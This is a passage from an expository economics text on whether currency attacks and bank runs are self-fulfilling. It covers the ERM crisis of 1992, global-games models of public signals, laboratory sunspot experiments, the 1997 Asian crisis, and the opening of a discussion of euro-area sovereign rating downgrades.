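Krugman accepted that governments weigh costs, but doubted that this made the crises self-fulfilling. In *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* (1996), he considered a peg whose fundamentals steadily worsen, so everybody knows it will eventually fall. In the example above, the gap would grow from 1 to 5, and the government would devalue without any attack once it reached 4. No trader wants to hold the currency on that day, so they all try to sell a little earlier, and the same reasoning leads them to sell earlier still. They end up attacking as soon as an attack can succeed, when the gap reaches 2. Expectations still bring the peg down, but the fundamentals allow only one reasonable set of expectations at each date.

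He also thought economists were too quick to call the attacks of 1992 unexplained. The countries attacked had high unemployment and wanted lower interest rates than Germany would allow, which gave traders good reason to doubt their promises.

Obstfeld and Timothy Kehoe, who discussed the paper when Krugman presented it, replied that the result depends on the assumption that the decline is certain. If the gap might shrink again, traders have no final date to reason backwards from, and both outcomes remain possible. This objection is strong in Britain's case. The Bundesbank's discount rate fell below 6 percent by the end of 1993, so a government that had held on for another year would have found the peg much easier to keep.

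Krugman's argument also implies that traders attack as soon as they can, yet the ERM seems to have been vulnerable for a couple of years before they attacked it. In a 1997 column for Slate, he still described most runs on currencies as rational responses to unsustainable policies, but called self-fulfilling crises a "hot topic". He gave up his general scepticism about such crises in 1999, after the Asian crisis.

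### Why the franc held

Traders attacked the French franc within days of sterling's exit. France, like Britain, had high unemployment and was being hurt by German interest rates. But its inflation was lower than Germany's and its exports were doing well, so it had less to gain from a devaluation. It had also kept the same central rate against the mark since 1987, and its government had staked its reputation on that rate.

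The franc also got much more help than sterling. On 23 September the French and German authorities jointly declared that the fundamentals justified the franc's central rate, and the Bundesbank supported the currency on a large scale. The attack faded. The Bundesbank's president had earlier hinted that other currencies might come under pressure, and they did. Both forecasts came true, but the Bundesbank backed the one about the franc with marks, so we can learn little from it about what words alone could have done.

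Traders attacked the franc again in the summer of 1993. On 2 August the ERM's members widened most of the bands to 15 percent either side, which Danielsson calls "basically a free float". The wider bands left France free to cut interest rates sharply and let its currency sink, as traders had expected, but it kept policy fairly tight. By the end of the year the franc was back inside its old, narrow band, and its central rate did not change before the euro replaced it.

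This is some of the best evidence that an attack in the ERM could be self-fulfilling. If traders had attacked the franc because French policy was about to loosen, that policy should have loosened once the narrow band was gone. Olivier Jeanne's *Are Currency Crises Self-fulfilling?* (1997) fitted a model with multiple equilibria to the franc between 1991 and 1993 and also found signs of self-fulfilling speculation. But, as in the studies of bank failures, the list of fundamentals may have left something out, such as traders' doubts about French politics.

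After its peg fell, Britain cut interest rates from 10 percent to 6 percent by January 1993, and the economy recovered while inflation stayed low. Traders had been right that the government would prefer lower rates to a strong pound. Some devaluation was therefore likely even without the attack, especially since Britain had not raised rates until the last day. The date, however, depended on the French referendum, the lira's fall and Schlesinger's reported remark. Expectations may also have determined whether Britain left the ERM or devalued within it. With more time, the government could have negotiated a lower rate within the ERM, as Italy had just done, although the lira's new rate lasted only a few days.

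## Public signals in models and laboratory experiments

Obstfeld's models show that the same peg can hold or fall, but they don't explain which outcome traders will expect. In the 1990s economists traced this gap to the seemingly harmless assumption that every trader knows exactly how strong the peg is and knows that all the others know it too. Without that assumption, fundamentals alone can decide the outcome. A widely read forecast can then make both outcomes possible again, even if it is less accurate than each trader's own information.

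### One threshold instead of two outcomes

In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games, in which each player sees the true situation with a small private error and so can't be sure what the others have seen. Morris and Shin applied the idea to currency pegs in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998).

Their result is easiest to follow in a simplified version, which *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) uses as a starting point. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the peg. Many small traders each decide whether to sell, and the peg falls if the share who sell is at least $\theta$. Selling costs $c$ and brings in 1 if the peg falls, so a trader gains on average by selling if the probability of a fall is above $c$.

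If everyone knows the peg's strength, $\theta$, the peg falls without an attack when $\theta \le 0$ and survives even if everyone sells when $\theta > 1$. For values in between, both outcomes are possible.

Now suppose each trader has only a private estimate of $\theta$, with a small error, and sells if the estimate is below some cutoff. Consider a trader whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff. This trader can't tell whether other people's errors were higher or lower, and might have the lowest estimate in the market, the highest, or any rank in between. Every share of sellers from 0 to 1 therefore seems equally likely. The peg falls if that share is at least $\theta$, which has a probability of $1-\theta$. At the cutoff, selling and holding must be equally good, so $1-\theta = c$, and the threshold is

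$$\theta^* = 1 - c.$$

If selling costs 0.4, pegs weaker than 0.6 fall and stronger ones survive.

Traders can no longer leave a peg of strength 0.3 alone, because doubts about much weaker pegs lead them to sell against stronger ones too. *Morris-Shin and Global Games* (Angeletos, 2004) sets out the steps. Suppose the errors in private estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 and selling costs 0.4. A trader whose estimate is below about 0.03 will sell even if they expect nobody else to, because the peg may be too weak to survive even without sales. Those sales bring down any peg weaker than about 0.14. Traders who work this out will sell on estimates up to 0.16, which brings down pegs up to 0.23. Further rounds raise this limit to 0.31, 0.37 and eventually 0.6. The same reasoning about very strong pegs lowers the strength above which a peg is sure to survive from 1 to 0.90, 0.83, 0.78 and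 eventually 0.6.

Morris and Shin write that a "grain of doubt" about what others believe can start a crisis even if everyone knows the peg is sound. In their model, each investor's estimate of the peg's strength is off by at most a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is 0.01, pegs below 0.2 are doomed, and the true strength is 0.5. Everyone knows that the peg isn't doomed, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, but this chain fails at the sixteenth layer. Morris and Shin suggest that rumours of political trouble in Chiapas before Mexico's 1994 crisis may have worked this way, by making investors unsure what others believed.

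The single threshold also lets economists predict a policy's effect, which they could not do with multiple equilibria. For example, a tax that raised the cost of selling from 0.4 to 0.5 would lower the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, so fewer pegs would fall.

Morris and Shin also recommended prominent public announcements, ideally made as if to a town hall meeting, where everyone can see that everyone else is listening. They thought the American rescue package for Mexico worked more because it was publicized than because it provided $40 billion. This advice assumes that people believe the announcement and that it is reassuring, since a gloomy one would be just as public.

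### What a public forecast adds

Suppose an agency publishes its own estimate of the peg's strength and all the traders read it. Economists measure accuracy by precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the typical error. Let $\alpha_x$ be the precision of each trader's private estimate and $\alpha_z$ the precision of the published one. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, credit Morris and Shin with the result that multiple equilibria return if

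$$\frac{\alpha_z}{\sqrt{\alpha_x}} > \sqrt{2\pi} \approx 2.51.$$

| Typical private error | Typical public error | $\alpha_z/\sqrt{\alpha_x}$ | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.6 | one |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 4.4 | more than one possible |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.4 | one |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.0 | more than one possible |

In the last row, the agency's typical error is five times as large as each trader's, but its estimate still restores the multiple equilibria.

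Multiple equilibria return only when the published figure falls in a middle band. With the errors in the second row and a selling cost of 0.4, the band runs from about 0.45 to 0.69. If the agency publishes 0.57, the peg's actual strength hardly matters, because traders bring down any peg weaker than 0.98 in one equilibrium and only pegs weaker than 0.02 in another.

Below the limit of 2.51 there is only one threshold, but it depends on the agency's forecast. In the first row, where the agency is less accurate, a forecast of 0.47 raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.78, and a forecast of 0.67 lowers it to 0.50. Traders should give the agency's figure only 14 percent of the weight in their own estimates, so the gap between the two forecasts changes what they believe about the peg by less than 0.03, yet it moves the threshold by 0.28.

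In the model, publishing an estimate of 0.47 causes pegs with strengths between 0.60 and 0.78 to collapse. Weaker pegs would have collapsed anyway.

Traders give a public signal more weight than their private information because it also helps them predict what other traders will do. Suppose a trader privately estimates 0.65 and an agency publishes 0.47. The trader may be confident that the agency's estimate is too pessimistic, but can't see the other traders' private estimates and knows they have all seen 0.47. The published figure is therefore the best available guide to what they will do, and it becomes a better guide because they use it in the same way. The more heavily traders rely on private information, the harder they are to predict.

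Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, describe indirect evidence from television. Michael Chwe found that advertisers pay more per viewer during the Super Bowl, the American football final, than during less popular programmes. Those who pay this premium tend to sell products that are worth more if other people buy them too, such as computers or beer, rather than products like batteries. Chwe attributes this to Super Bowl viewers knowing how many others are watching.

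### Prices and earlier attacks as public signals

Traders can share a public signal without a published forecast, because they can all watch prices. Angeletos and Werning mention Argentina in 2001, where the media reported all year on falling bank deposits and the worsening price of pesos for future delivery. In their model, traders with more accurate private information trade on it more confidently, which makes the market price a more accurate public signal. In their main case, multiple equilibria always return when the errors in private information are small enough, the opposite of the 1998 result.

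Past attacks are also public signals. In a model by Angeletos and colleagues, traders can attack a peg repeatedly while their private information improves. Everyone knows that a peg that has survived an attack can't be very weak, so for a time no further attack is possible. Later an attack becomes possible again but need not happen. In this model, fundamentals may determine whether a peg eventually falls but not when, and the record suggests something similar about sterling.

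A government's defence can also be a signal. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) gives the example of a heavy police presence, from which citizens may infer that their leader fears collapse. Whether such a measure helps or backfires depends partly on how precise citizens' own information is.

### Over-reaction to public information

If people give a public forecast more weight than its accuracy deserves, they also spread its mistakes. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied this in a model where each person picks a number and wants it to be close both to the truth and to the numbers other people pick. Let $r$ be the importance of matching others. In equilibrium, the weight that people put on the public signal is

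$$\frac{\alpha_z}{\alpha_z + (1-r)\,\alpha_x}.$$

If the two signals are equally precise, someone who cares only about the truth gives each a weight of one half. With $r = 0.75$, the public signal gets a weight of 0.8. The extra weight is rational, because each person correctly expects the others to rely on the public signal.

The table uses $r = 0.75$ and a private precision of 16.

| Public precision | Weight it deserves | Weight it gets | Average squared distance from the truth |
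|---|---|---|---|
| no public signal | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.043 |

A poor public signal leaves people further from the truth than no signal. They are better off with the signal once it is more than half as precise as their private information.

Many readers took this as an argument against openness at central banks. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model favours openness, because more public information does harm only in very special circumstances and a public signal as precise as private ones is better than none. In the model, making public information more precise can do harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise as public information, which seems unlikely for a central bank with a large research staff.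 Morris, Shin and Tong replied under the same title and called the comment an important contribution that opened a debate about the size of the effect.

James and Lawler (2007) then added a central bank that also acts on the economy directly, and found that it should never disclose its information, presumably because it can use what it knows to set policy without giving people something to over-react to. The 2002 result also depends on the assumption that one person's gain from matching others is another's loss. That may be true of traders trying to outguess each other, but it isn't true of depositors, who all gain if they all keep their money in the bank.

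### Which banks suffer runs

Goldstein and Pauzner derived their threshold for runs in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (2005) by turning Diamond and Dybvig's bank into a global game, in which depositors receive slightly different information about how much the bank's assets will pay. The proof was harder than for currency attacks because, once a bank has run out of cash, each further withdrawal makes withdrawing less attractive, as more people share the same money. Morris and Shin note in their survey that Goldstein and Pauzner solved this problem by assuming that every error in depositors' information within a fixed range is equally likely.

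Their approach gives a threshold for the earlier bank with 100 depositors, 25 of whom need their money early. A depositor at the threshold thinks the share of the other 75 who run is equally likely to take any value. The thresholds below assume that depositors care only about average payoffs.

| Early payment promised | Return below which depositors leave even if the others stay | Return below which they run in the global game |
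|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.60 |
| 1.20 | 1.29 | 2.21 |
| 1.28 | 1.41 | 2.77 |

If the return lies between the last two columns, depositors run only because they fear that others will. Yet a forecaster who knew the return could predict the run, so predicting a run from fundamentals doesn't prove it was unavoidable. This complicates the evidence from American bank failures, which rests largely on how well banks' accounts predicted the failures.

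Here a bank whose assets pay 2 is certain to face a run if it promises 1.28, and is safe only if it promises less than about 1.17. Goldstein and Pauzner could also calculate how likely a run was, which answers Postlewaite and Vives's complaint about the original model. They found conditions under which people are still better off with the bank than without it.

### One large trader

In these models every trader is too small to affect the outcome alone. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta, Morris and Shin, 2004) adds a single large trader to the small ones.

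Suppose the large trader controls a fifth of the money that could attack the peg, and selling costs 0.4. If the small traders see the large one sell, they need to supply only the rest of the money needed to break the peg. The reasoning that gave $1-c$ now gives a threshold of $1 - 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. If they see the large trader stay out, the threshold is $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. Pegs between 0.48 and 0.68 therefore fall if the large trader is seen to sell and survive if it is seen to stay out.

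This calculation leaves out what small traders learn from the sale. If they think the large trader is well informed, seeing it sell also persuades them that the peg is weak. Corsetti and colleagues found that the large trader's influence is much stronger when others can see it move first. If everyone acts at the same time, its presence can still make small traders more aggressive, but the effect may be small or zero, depending on how well informed each side is.

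A trader who is trying to break a currency peg has a reason to sell early and let people know, although traders usually hide big sales to get a better price.

### Announcements in the laboratory

Unlike a published estimate of a peg's strength, a sunspot contains no information, and theorists disagree about how much it can affect behavior once people have private information. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, found that the 1998 model still has a single threshold even if traders can observe sunspots.

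Mitkov (2024), in *Private Sunspots in Games of Coordinated Attack*, studied a different case, in which the fundamentals are known but a defender secretly prepares for an attack. Suppose an attack succeeds if half the traders join, joining costs 0.4, and success pays $1.2 - q$, where $q$ is the probability of attack that the defender has prepared for. If everyone sees the same sunspot, $q$ can be anything from 0 to 80 percent. If each trader sees the sunspot slightly differently, a trader at the cutoff between joining and staying out thinks success is as likely as failure. Joining then breaks even when $0.5(1.2 - q) = 0.4$, so $q$ must be 40 percent.

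Experiments can separate a forecast's effect from the effect of fundamentals, because the experimenter sets both. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the basic theory in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Each session had 15 participants, who chose between a safe option and an attack ten times in each of 16 rounds. The safe option paid 20 or 50 points. An attack paid between 10 and 90 points if enough people joined, and nothing otherwise. Fewer people were needed when the amount was higher. In some sessions everyone saw the amount, while in others each person saw a private figure within 10 points of it.

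Participants settled on cutoffs in both kinds of session, and the differences were small. With private figures, the cutoffs were closer to the global-games prediction. When everyone saw the same figure, people attacked somewhat more readily, which moved them towards the outcome that paid the group best. Outcomes were about equally predictable in both, so having several equilibria in theory didn't make behaviour erratic. However, the public information concerned only the payoffs, and nobody announced what the group was going to do.

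In *Do Sunspots Matter?* (2014), Jasmina Arifovic and Janet Hua Jiang had groups of ten depositors repeatedly choose whether to withdraw their money. In each round, the depositors saw an announcement forecasting that withdrawals would be above or below a certain number. The instructions explained that the forecasts were random and could be wrong, and that the experimenters knew no more than the participants did. Arifovic and Jiang varied how many depositors had to leave their money in the bank for doing so to earn more than withdrawing.

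Whatever the forecast, people left their money in the bank when only a few had to stay and withdrew it when nearly everyone had to. When about seven in ten had to stay, groups often learned to follow the forecast, running when it predicted many withdrawals and staying when it predicted few. This is the clearest experimental case of a self-fulfilling forecast, because the forecast contained no information and the participants had been told so.

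Both outcomes were equilibria at all three levels, so in theory a forecast could have decided which one occurred at any of them. But it did so only where people had no strong view of their own about what the others would do.

The wording of an announcement also matters. In *Sunspots in the Laboratory* (2005), John Duffy and Eric Fisher ran small markets that could settle at either a high or a low price, and made a random announcement before trading began. Traders could coordinate on a forecast of "high" or "low", but they didn't coordinate on "sunshine" or "rain", although those announcements were just as public and random. A sunspot seems to need a meaning that everyone already shares. People could in theory learn to associate "rain" with low prices, but they would need some reason to start.

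Duffy and Fisher also varied the trading rules. Announcements mattered when traders submitted their orders simultaneously and saw a single price afterwards, but had less effect when traders could watch each other's bids and offers as they came in. This fits the idea that people use an announcement to predict what others will do, and need it less when they can see what others are doing.

Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann tested Morris and Shin's model of over-reaction to public signals in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2014). Participants gave public signals more weight than equally precise private ones, and this weight increased when matching others mattered more. But it was smaller than the model predicts, apparently because participants underestimated how much a public signal reveals about others' beliefs. Real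 readers may therefore over-react less than those in the model.

### When an announcement decides the outcome

A forecast can cause a bank or peg to fail only if both survival and failure are possible to begin with, which rules out very weak and very strong banks and pegs. The bank-run experiments suggest that the range is narrower in practice, because an announcement changes people's behavior only when they are unsure what others will do. A peg that only a near-unanimous attack could break is probably safe from most forecasts, even if its collapse is an equilibrium in the model.

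The announcement must also be a public signal that points to a clear action. A forecast of withdrawals points to a clearer action than a technical judgement about a bank's assets. Live data on what others are doing can weaken the announcement's effect or, like the price in Angeletos and Werning's model, become a stronger public signal itself.

Doubts about a forecast's quality may affect lenders and currency traders differently. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) finds that when people can't tell how reliable a piece of news is, more of them choose whichever action has a certain payoff. Lenders to a government or a firm get that certainty by taking their money back, and currency traders get it by not attacking. A warning from an unknown source could therefore start a run on a borrower without prompting an attack on a currency peg.

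The sunspot experiments did not test the effect of a forecaster's reputation. Participants knew that the announcements were random, and the stakes were small. Outside the laboratory, readers follow forecasters partly because the forecasters have been right before, and each reader knows that the others have seen the same record. A real forecast should therefore have more influence than a random announcement.

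## The Asian crisis of 1997

In the second half of 1997, foreign banks and investors pulled money out of five East Asian countries so quickly that three of them needed emergency loans. The crisis began with an attack on Thailand's currency peg. Britain's economy had recovered after sterling fell, but the Asian economies collapsed after their currencies fell. Economists disagree about whether the lenders ruined countries that could have paid their debts or realized too late that those countries couldn't pay.

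### From the baht to the Korean rescue

Thailand held the baht at about 25 to the dollar. Thai banks and finance companies borrowed dollars abroad, mostly for a year or less, and lent much of the money to property developers, who earned only baht. In February 1997 one developer, Samprasong Land, missed a payment on its foreign debt. Over the next few months the central bank lent about $8 billion to troubled financial firms. It also promised nearly all its dollars to speculators and others under forward contracts, so its official reserves of $31 billion greatly overstated what it could spend. In late June the government stopped supporting Finance One, a large finance company, and on 2 July it let the baht float.

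By mid-August the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia had stopped defending their currencies too. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, arranged a $17 billion package for Thailand in August and a $40 billion package for Indonesia on 31 October. By then lenders were also pulling money out of Korea, where several large conglomerates had failed during the year. Korea signed a $57 billion agreement on 4 December, but the won kept falling. On 24 December the IMF sped up its payments, and foreign banks began to renew their loans to Korea instead of demanding repayment.

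*The Onset of the East Asian Financial Crisis* (Radelet and Sachs, 2000) estimates that private lenders and investors put a net $93 billion into the five countries in 1996 and took out a net $12 billion in 1997. This $105 billion swing equalled about 11 percent of the countries' annual output. Commercial banks accounted for $77 billion of it, while foreign companies' direct investment hardly changed. Bank lending was still growing in the first half of 1997, so nearly all the withdrawals came after the baht's fall.

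In June 1997, short-term debts to foreign banks were 2.1 times the central bank's reserves in Korea, 1.7 times in Indonesia and 1.5 times in Thailand. The ratio was 0.8 in the Philippines and 0.6 in Malaysia.

### Radelet and Sachs: a panic

Steven Radelet and Jeffrey Sachs, then at Harvard, argued that these countries' problems called for a moderate adjustment, and that a panic turned them into a disaster. In their account, lenders can panic about a solvent borrower if it owes more in the short term than it can quickly pay, no single lender is big enough to cover the gap, and nobody acts as lender of last resort. Korea's reserves covered just under half of its short-term bank debt, so each foreign bank, like a depositor in a bank run, had reason to pull its money out if it expected the others to.

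Their main evidence is that hardly anyone saw the crisis coming. The five governments had roughly balanced budgets or surpluses, and inflation was below 10 percent. At the end of 1996, investors asked for only 0.43 percentage points more interest on Thai government bonds than on American ones. Even in August 1997, Goldman Sachs forecast that the dollar would trade at 2,500 Indonesian rupiah in three months, but by late October it was at 3,610. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Asian Economic Crisis* (1998) concluded that no serious commentator had forecast the crisis with any precision.

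A published forecast of collapse therefore can't have started this run. If the crisis fulfilled a forecast, that forecast was each lender's own expectation of what the other lenders would do. The baht's fall gave all of them the same reason to revise that expectation on the same day.

### A bank run on a whole country

Roberto Chang and Andrés Velasco applied the Diamond–Dybvig model to a country in *The Asian Liquidity Crisis* (1998). They call a country's financial system internationally illiquid if the foreign currency it might have to pay out soon exceeds the foreign currency it can get at short notice. The country's banks and firms correspond to the bank in the original model, its foreign lenders to the depositors, and its factories and office blocks to the loans that nobody can sell quickly.

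A central bank can usually stop a run on domestic banks by printing money and lending it to them. But if Thailand's central bank did this while the baht was pegged to the dollar, depositors could withdraw the new baht and exchange them for dollars at the fixed rate, which would use up the central bank's reserves. Chang and Velasco conclude in *Financial Crises in Emerging Markets* that a run on the banks then becomes a run on the currency. The central bank can't print dollars, so it may be able to save either the banks or the peg, but not both.

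Giving up the peg preserves the reserves but can bankrupt borrowers with dollar debts. A hypothetical Thai firm has assets worth 350 million baht and a debt of $10 million. At 25 baht to the dollar, it owes 250 million baht and is solvent. At 39 baht, the rate in late October 1997, it owes 390 million and is insolvent, although its business hasn't changed. Its bank then has a bad loan, which gives foreign lenders another reason to withdraw their money.

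### Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini: weak economies

Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini argued in *What Caused the Asian Currency and Financial Crisis?* (1998, published as an article in 1999) that the crisis reflected existing weaknesses. They accepted that herding made the collapse worse than those weaknesses warranted.

One weakness was the current account deficit, the amount by which a country spends more abroad than it earns there. Thailand's averaged 7 percent of annual output between 1994 and 1996. Another was poor investment. Corsetti and colleagues noted in a summary of the paper that 20 of Korea's 30 largest conglomerates earned less on their capital in 1996 than it cost them.

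Some economists blamed much of the bad investment on implicit guarantees. Banks and their lenders expected the government to rescue them if loans went bad, so they took too many risks, a problem called moral hazard. The guarantees also explain how a government with a balanced budget could face the kind of attack in Krugman's 1979 model. Lending to Thai firms and households came to about 140 percent of annual output. If 13 percent of those loans went bad and the government covered the loss, the bill would be about 18 percent of a year's output. Investors who expected the government to print money to pay that bill would sell the currency before the deficit appeared in any budget.

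*Fundamental Determinants of the Asian Crisis* (Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini, 2001) tested these ideas on 24 countries. It measured each country's crisis in 1997 by the fall in its currency and reserves. Crises were worse in countries that combined an appreciating currency with a large deficit, or bad loans with a lending boom. In most of the tests, these weaknesses clearly mattered only where reserves were low.

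Their figures for bad loans are shaky. For Korea, they averaged one source's 0.8 percent for the end of 1996 and another's 16 percent for the third quarter of 1997 to get 8.4 percent. The later figure partly reflects the crisis it is supposed to explain. But the worst of the run on Korea came after September, so 16 percent may still be closer to the truth than the 0.8 percent that banks had admitted to.

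### Krugman changes his mind

Krugman had doubted that currency crises were self-fulfilling, but he didn't think his older models fitted Asia either. In *What Happened to Asia?* (Krugman, 1998), he pointed out that the governments had no large deficits to finance and no mass unemployment to reduce by devaluing. He blamed the crisis on a bubble created by guaranteed lending, and described the fall in currencies as more a symptom than a cause.

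In one of his examples, the owner of a finance company borrows $100 million with a government guarantee and invests none of his own money. A safe investment would return $107 million. A risky one would return $120 million or $80 million with equal chances, so on average it earns nothing. The owner still prefers the risky one because he keeps the $20 million if it succeeds and the government covers the loss if it fails, so his average gain is $10 million instead of $7 million.

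Such lenders also bid up the price of land. Suppose a plot will bring in 100 with a probability of one third and 25 otherwise, making it worth 50 on average. Companies that can ignore their losses will bid the price up to 100. If the guarantee disappears, the price falls back to 50. Falling prices then expose which companies are insolvent, and their closure lowers prices further. Even in this version, Krugman thought the cycle could make a country vulnerable to a self-fulfilling crisis.

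Radelet and Sachs replied that about three fifths of the foreign money had gone to private firms that couldn't count on a rescue. In 1999 Krugman moved closer to their view, with a model in which lenders drive down the currency by pulling out their money. The fall ruins firms with foreign debts, which makes the lenders' decision to leave reasonable.

### Which evidence separates the explanations

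Warning indicators don't distinguish well between crises caused by weak fundamentals and those caused by panic, because weak fundamentals may also show which countries are vulnerable to a panic, as Berg and Pattillo (1999) point out. *External Vulnerability in Emerging Market Economies*, an IMF study, found that a few measures of fundamentals and liquidity together explained the crises of 1994, 1997 and 1998.

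Even a high ratio of short-term debt to reserves, the main indicator cited for the panic view, can be read as a symptom of weak projects. Benmelech and Dvir argue that when projects get worse, lenders refuse to make long-term loans and banks have to borrow short-term instead.

The countries that escaped the crisis are more informative. The table combines debt ratios from Radelet and Sachs with figures from Corsetti and colleagues, whose crisis index is more negative for worse crises.

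| Country | Current account, 1994–96 (% of output) | Bad loans (% of bank assets) | Short-term debt to reserves, June 1997 | Crisis index, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | −7.2 | 13.3 | 1.5 | −47.8 |
| Malaysia | −6.4 | 9.9 | 0.6 | −38.8 |
| Korea | −2.5 | 8.4 | 2.1 | −38.6 |
| Indonesia | −2.9 | 12.9 | 1.7 | −38.3 |
| Philippines | −4.6 | 14.0 | 0.8 | −29.8 |
| Taiwan | 2.9 | 3.9 | 0.2 | −11.4 |
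| India | −1.2 | 17.3 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Pakistan | −5.3 | 17.5 | 2.4 | 11.4 |

Taiwan fits both explanations, because it had sound banks, a surplus and ample reserves. India had more bad loans than any of the five crisis countries and escaped, which suggests that bad loans do little harm without short-term foreign debt, though India also restricted the movement of capital. Malaysia is hard to explain under the panic view, because its currency crisis was as bad as Korea's even though it had enough reserves to repay its short-term bank debt. It didn't need an IMF rescue, however. Pakistan looked weak on every measure but had no crisis until 1998, which is easier to explain if a crisis also needs a trigger.

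Lenders who expect a rescue have no reason to charge for risk, so the failure to forecast the crisis is weaker evidence of panic than it looks. Share prices are a better test because nobody guarantees shareholders against losses. The Thai stock market fell by 40 percent in 1996, and Korean shares fell sharply, while foreign banks kept lending to both countries. This fits the idea that banks were relying on guarantees. In Indonesia, however, share prices rose until the crisis began, so shareholders there saw no more danger than the banks did.

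The speed of recovery favours the panic view, at least for Korea. Sachs (1999) wrote in *Creditor Panics* that a sharp downturn after a panic is typically followed by a nearly equally sharp recovery. Corsetti and colleagues expected the damage from years of bad investment to take longer to repair. Korea's output fell by more than 5 percent in 1998 and grew by more than 10 percent in 1999, although Corsetti and colleagues themselves reported that Asian firms had made slow progress in restructuring their debts. But a cheap currency and public money for the banks also helped. Indonesia's output fell by about 13 percent in 1998 and barely grew in 1999, although Radelet and Sachs considered it the clearest case of panic. The panic there destroyed the country's banks and helped bring down its government, so a panic can evidently do lasting damage.

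The agreement to renew Korean debt is the closest thing to an experiment. The $57 billion package hadn't stopped the run, and the won fell to nearly 2,000 to the dollar just before Christmas. Then the foreign banks agreed to act together, and early in 1998 they exchanged short-term loans, about a third of the foreign debt due that year, for longer ones. By late March the won was at about 1,400. The agreement would have made little sense if the banks had been leaving because Korea could never repay.

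However, the Korean government guaranteed the new loans, so lenders had to trust only the government to repay, not the Korean banks that had borrowed the money. The guarantee also gave lenders much of the rescue that Corsetti and colleagues thought they had been counting on. The episode is therefore good evidence that Korea as a country was illiquid and not insolvent, but little evidence of how many of its banks and firms were sound.

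Thailand would probably have had to devalue in 1997 even without a panic, because its exports had stopped growing, its property lenders were failing and it had already committed its reserves. Korea and Indonesia might well have suffered only a slowdown and some bank failures if lenders had not fled after July.

### The Indonesian bank closures

The IMF wanted to show that Indonesia was serious about reform. In early November 1997, as part of the IMF programme, the government closed 16 banks it considered insolvent. It promised to repay their depositors only up to 20 million rupiah each, and made no such promise to depositors at the banks that stayed open. One of the closed banks belonged to a son of President Suharto, and many Indonesians concluded that no bank was safe.

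Depositors moved their money to state-owned and foreign banks or took it out of the banking system. According to a confidential IMF review that *The New York Times* reported in January 1998, they withdrew $2 billion, and two thirds of the country's banks had suffered runs by the end of November. The review concluded that the closures had set off a flight to safety instead of improving confidence. Wade and Veneroso report in *The Asian Crisis* that Sachs complained the IMF had "screamed fire in the theatre".

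The IMF publicly blamed the continuing decline on contagion, political uncertainty and governments that didn't carry out what they had agreed. This probably doesn't fully explain the bank runs, because many banks were short of cash by mid-November, before Korea signed its agreement and before news of Suharto's illness on 5 December. But the rupiah had been falling since August and some of the banks really were insolvent, so there might have been runs even without the bank closures.

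Indonesia's bank closures warned the public that other banks might close, as a gloomy forecast could have done. They also changed what depositors stood to lose, because they came with evidence that the government wouldn't repay large depositors in full. Moving money to a state bank was therefore sensible, even for someone whose own bank was sound. Radelet and Sachs thought the government should have put weak banks into receivership and protected their depositors. The government guaranteed all bank deposits in late January 1998.

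That month the IMF and several foreign governments also publicly condemned Indonesia's draft budget for raising spending by 32 percent, and the markets plunged. The whole increase came from the fall in the rupiah, and within three weeks the IMF quietly approved a budget that raised spending by 46 percent. Investors had good reason to react to the criticism even if they thought it mistaken, because the critics controlled the loans that Indonesia needed.

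For months the Thai government had insisted that Finance One was healthy, that reserves were plentiful and that it wouldn't devalue the baht. All three statements proved false, which gave investors less reason to believe similar statements from neighbouring governments, even if those were true.

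## Sovereign rating downgrades in the euro crisis

No published forecast set off the Asian crisis. But when lenders lost confidence in several euro members between 2010 and 2012, three credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, were publishing forecasts about all of them. European politicians accused the agencies of pushing countries towards default by downgrading them.

A sovereign rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely a government is to default on its debt. S&P's grades run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for default, and each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or better count as investment grade. Many funds are not allowed to hold anything lower, so a downgrade can force them to sell even if their managers disagree with it. Agencies rarely rate a company above its government, so a government's downgrade can also make borrowing more expensive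 for the country's companies.

Lenders' own opinion of a country shows in its spread, the extra yearly interest its ten-year bonds pay over Germany's. Italian and Spanish spreads were close to zero until 2008 and still below 1 percentage point at the start of 2010, but had passed 5 points by the summer of 2012, according to Foco Económico's *Self-fullfilling Profecies in Sovereign Debt Markets*.

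### A state that borrows money it cannot print

At the end of 2011, the American government owed more relative to national output than the euro members did as a group, and Britain was catching up. But lenders pulled out only from the euro area. In *Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone*, De Grauwe and Ji (2013) attribute this difference to who controls the currency.

If the British government runs short of pounds, the Bank of England can create as many as the government needs. Its lenders will therefore get their pounds, though they may lose to inflation. Spain's government owed euros, which only the European Central Bank (ECB) could create. EU law barred the ECB from lending to governments directly, and before 2012 nobody knew how many government bonds it would buy from investors. Spain was therefore in much the same position as a country with dollar debts.

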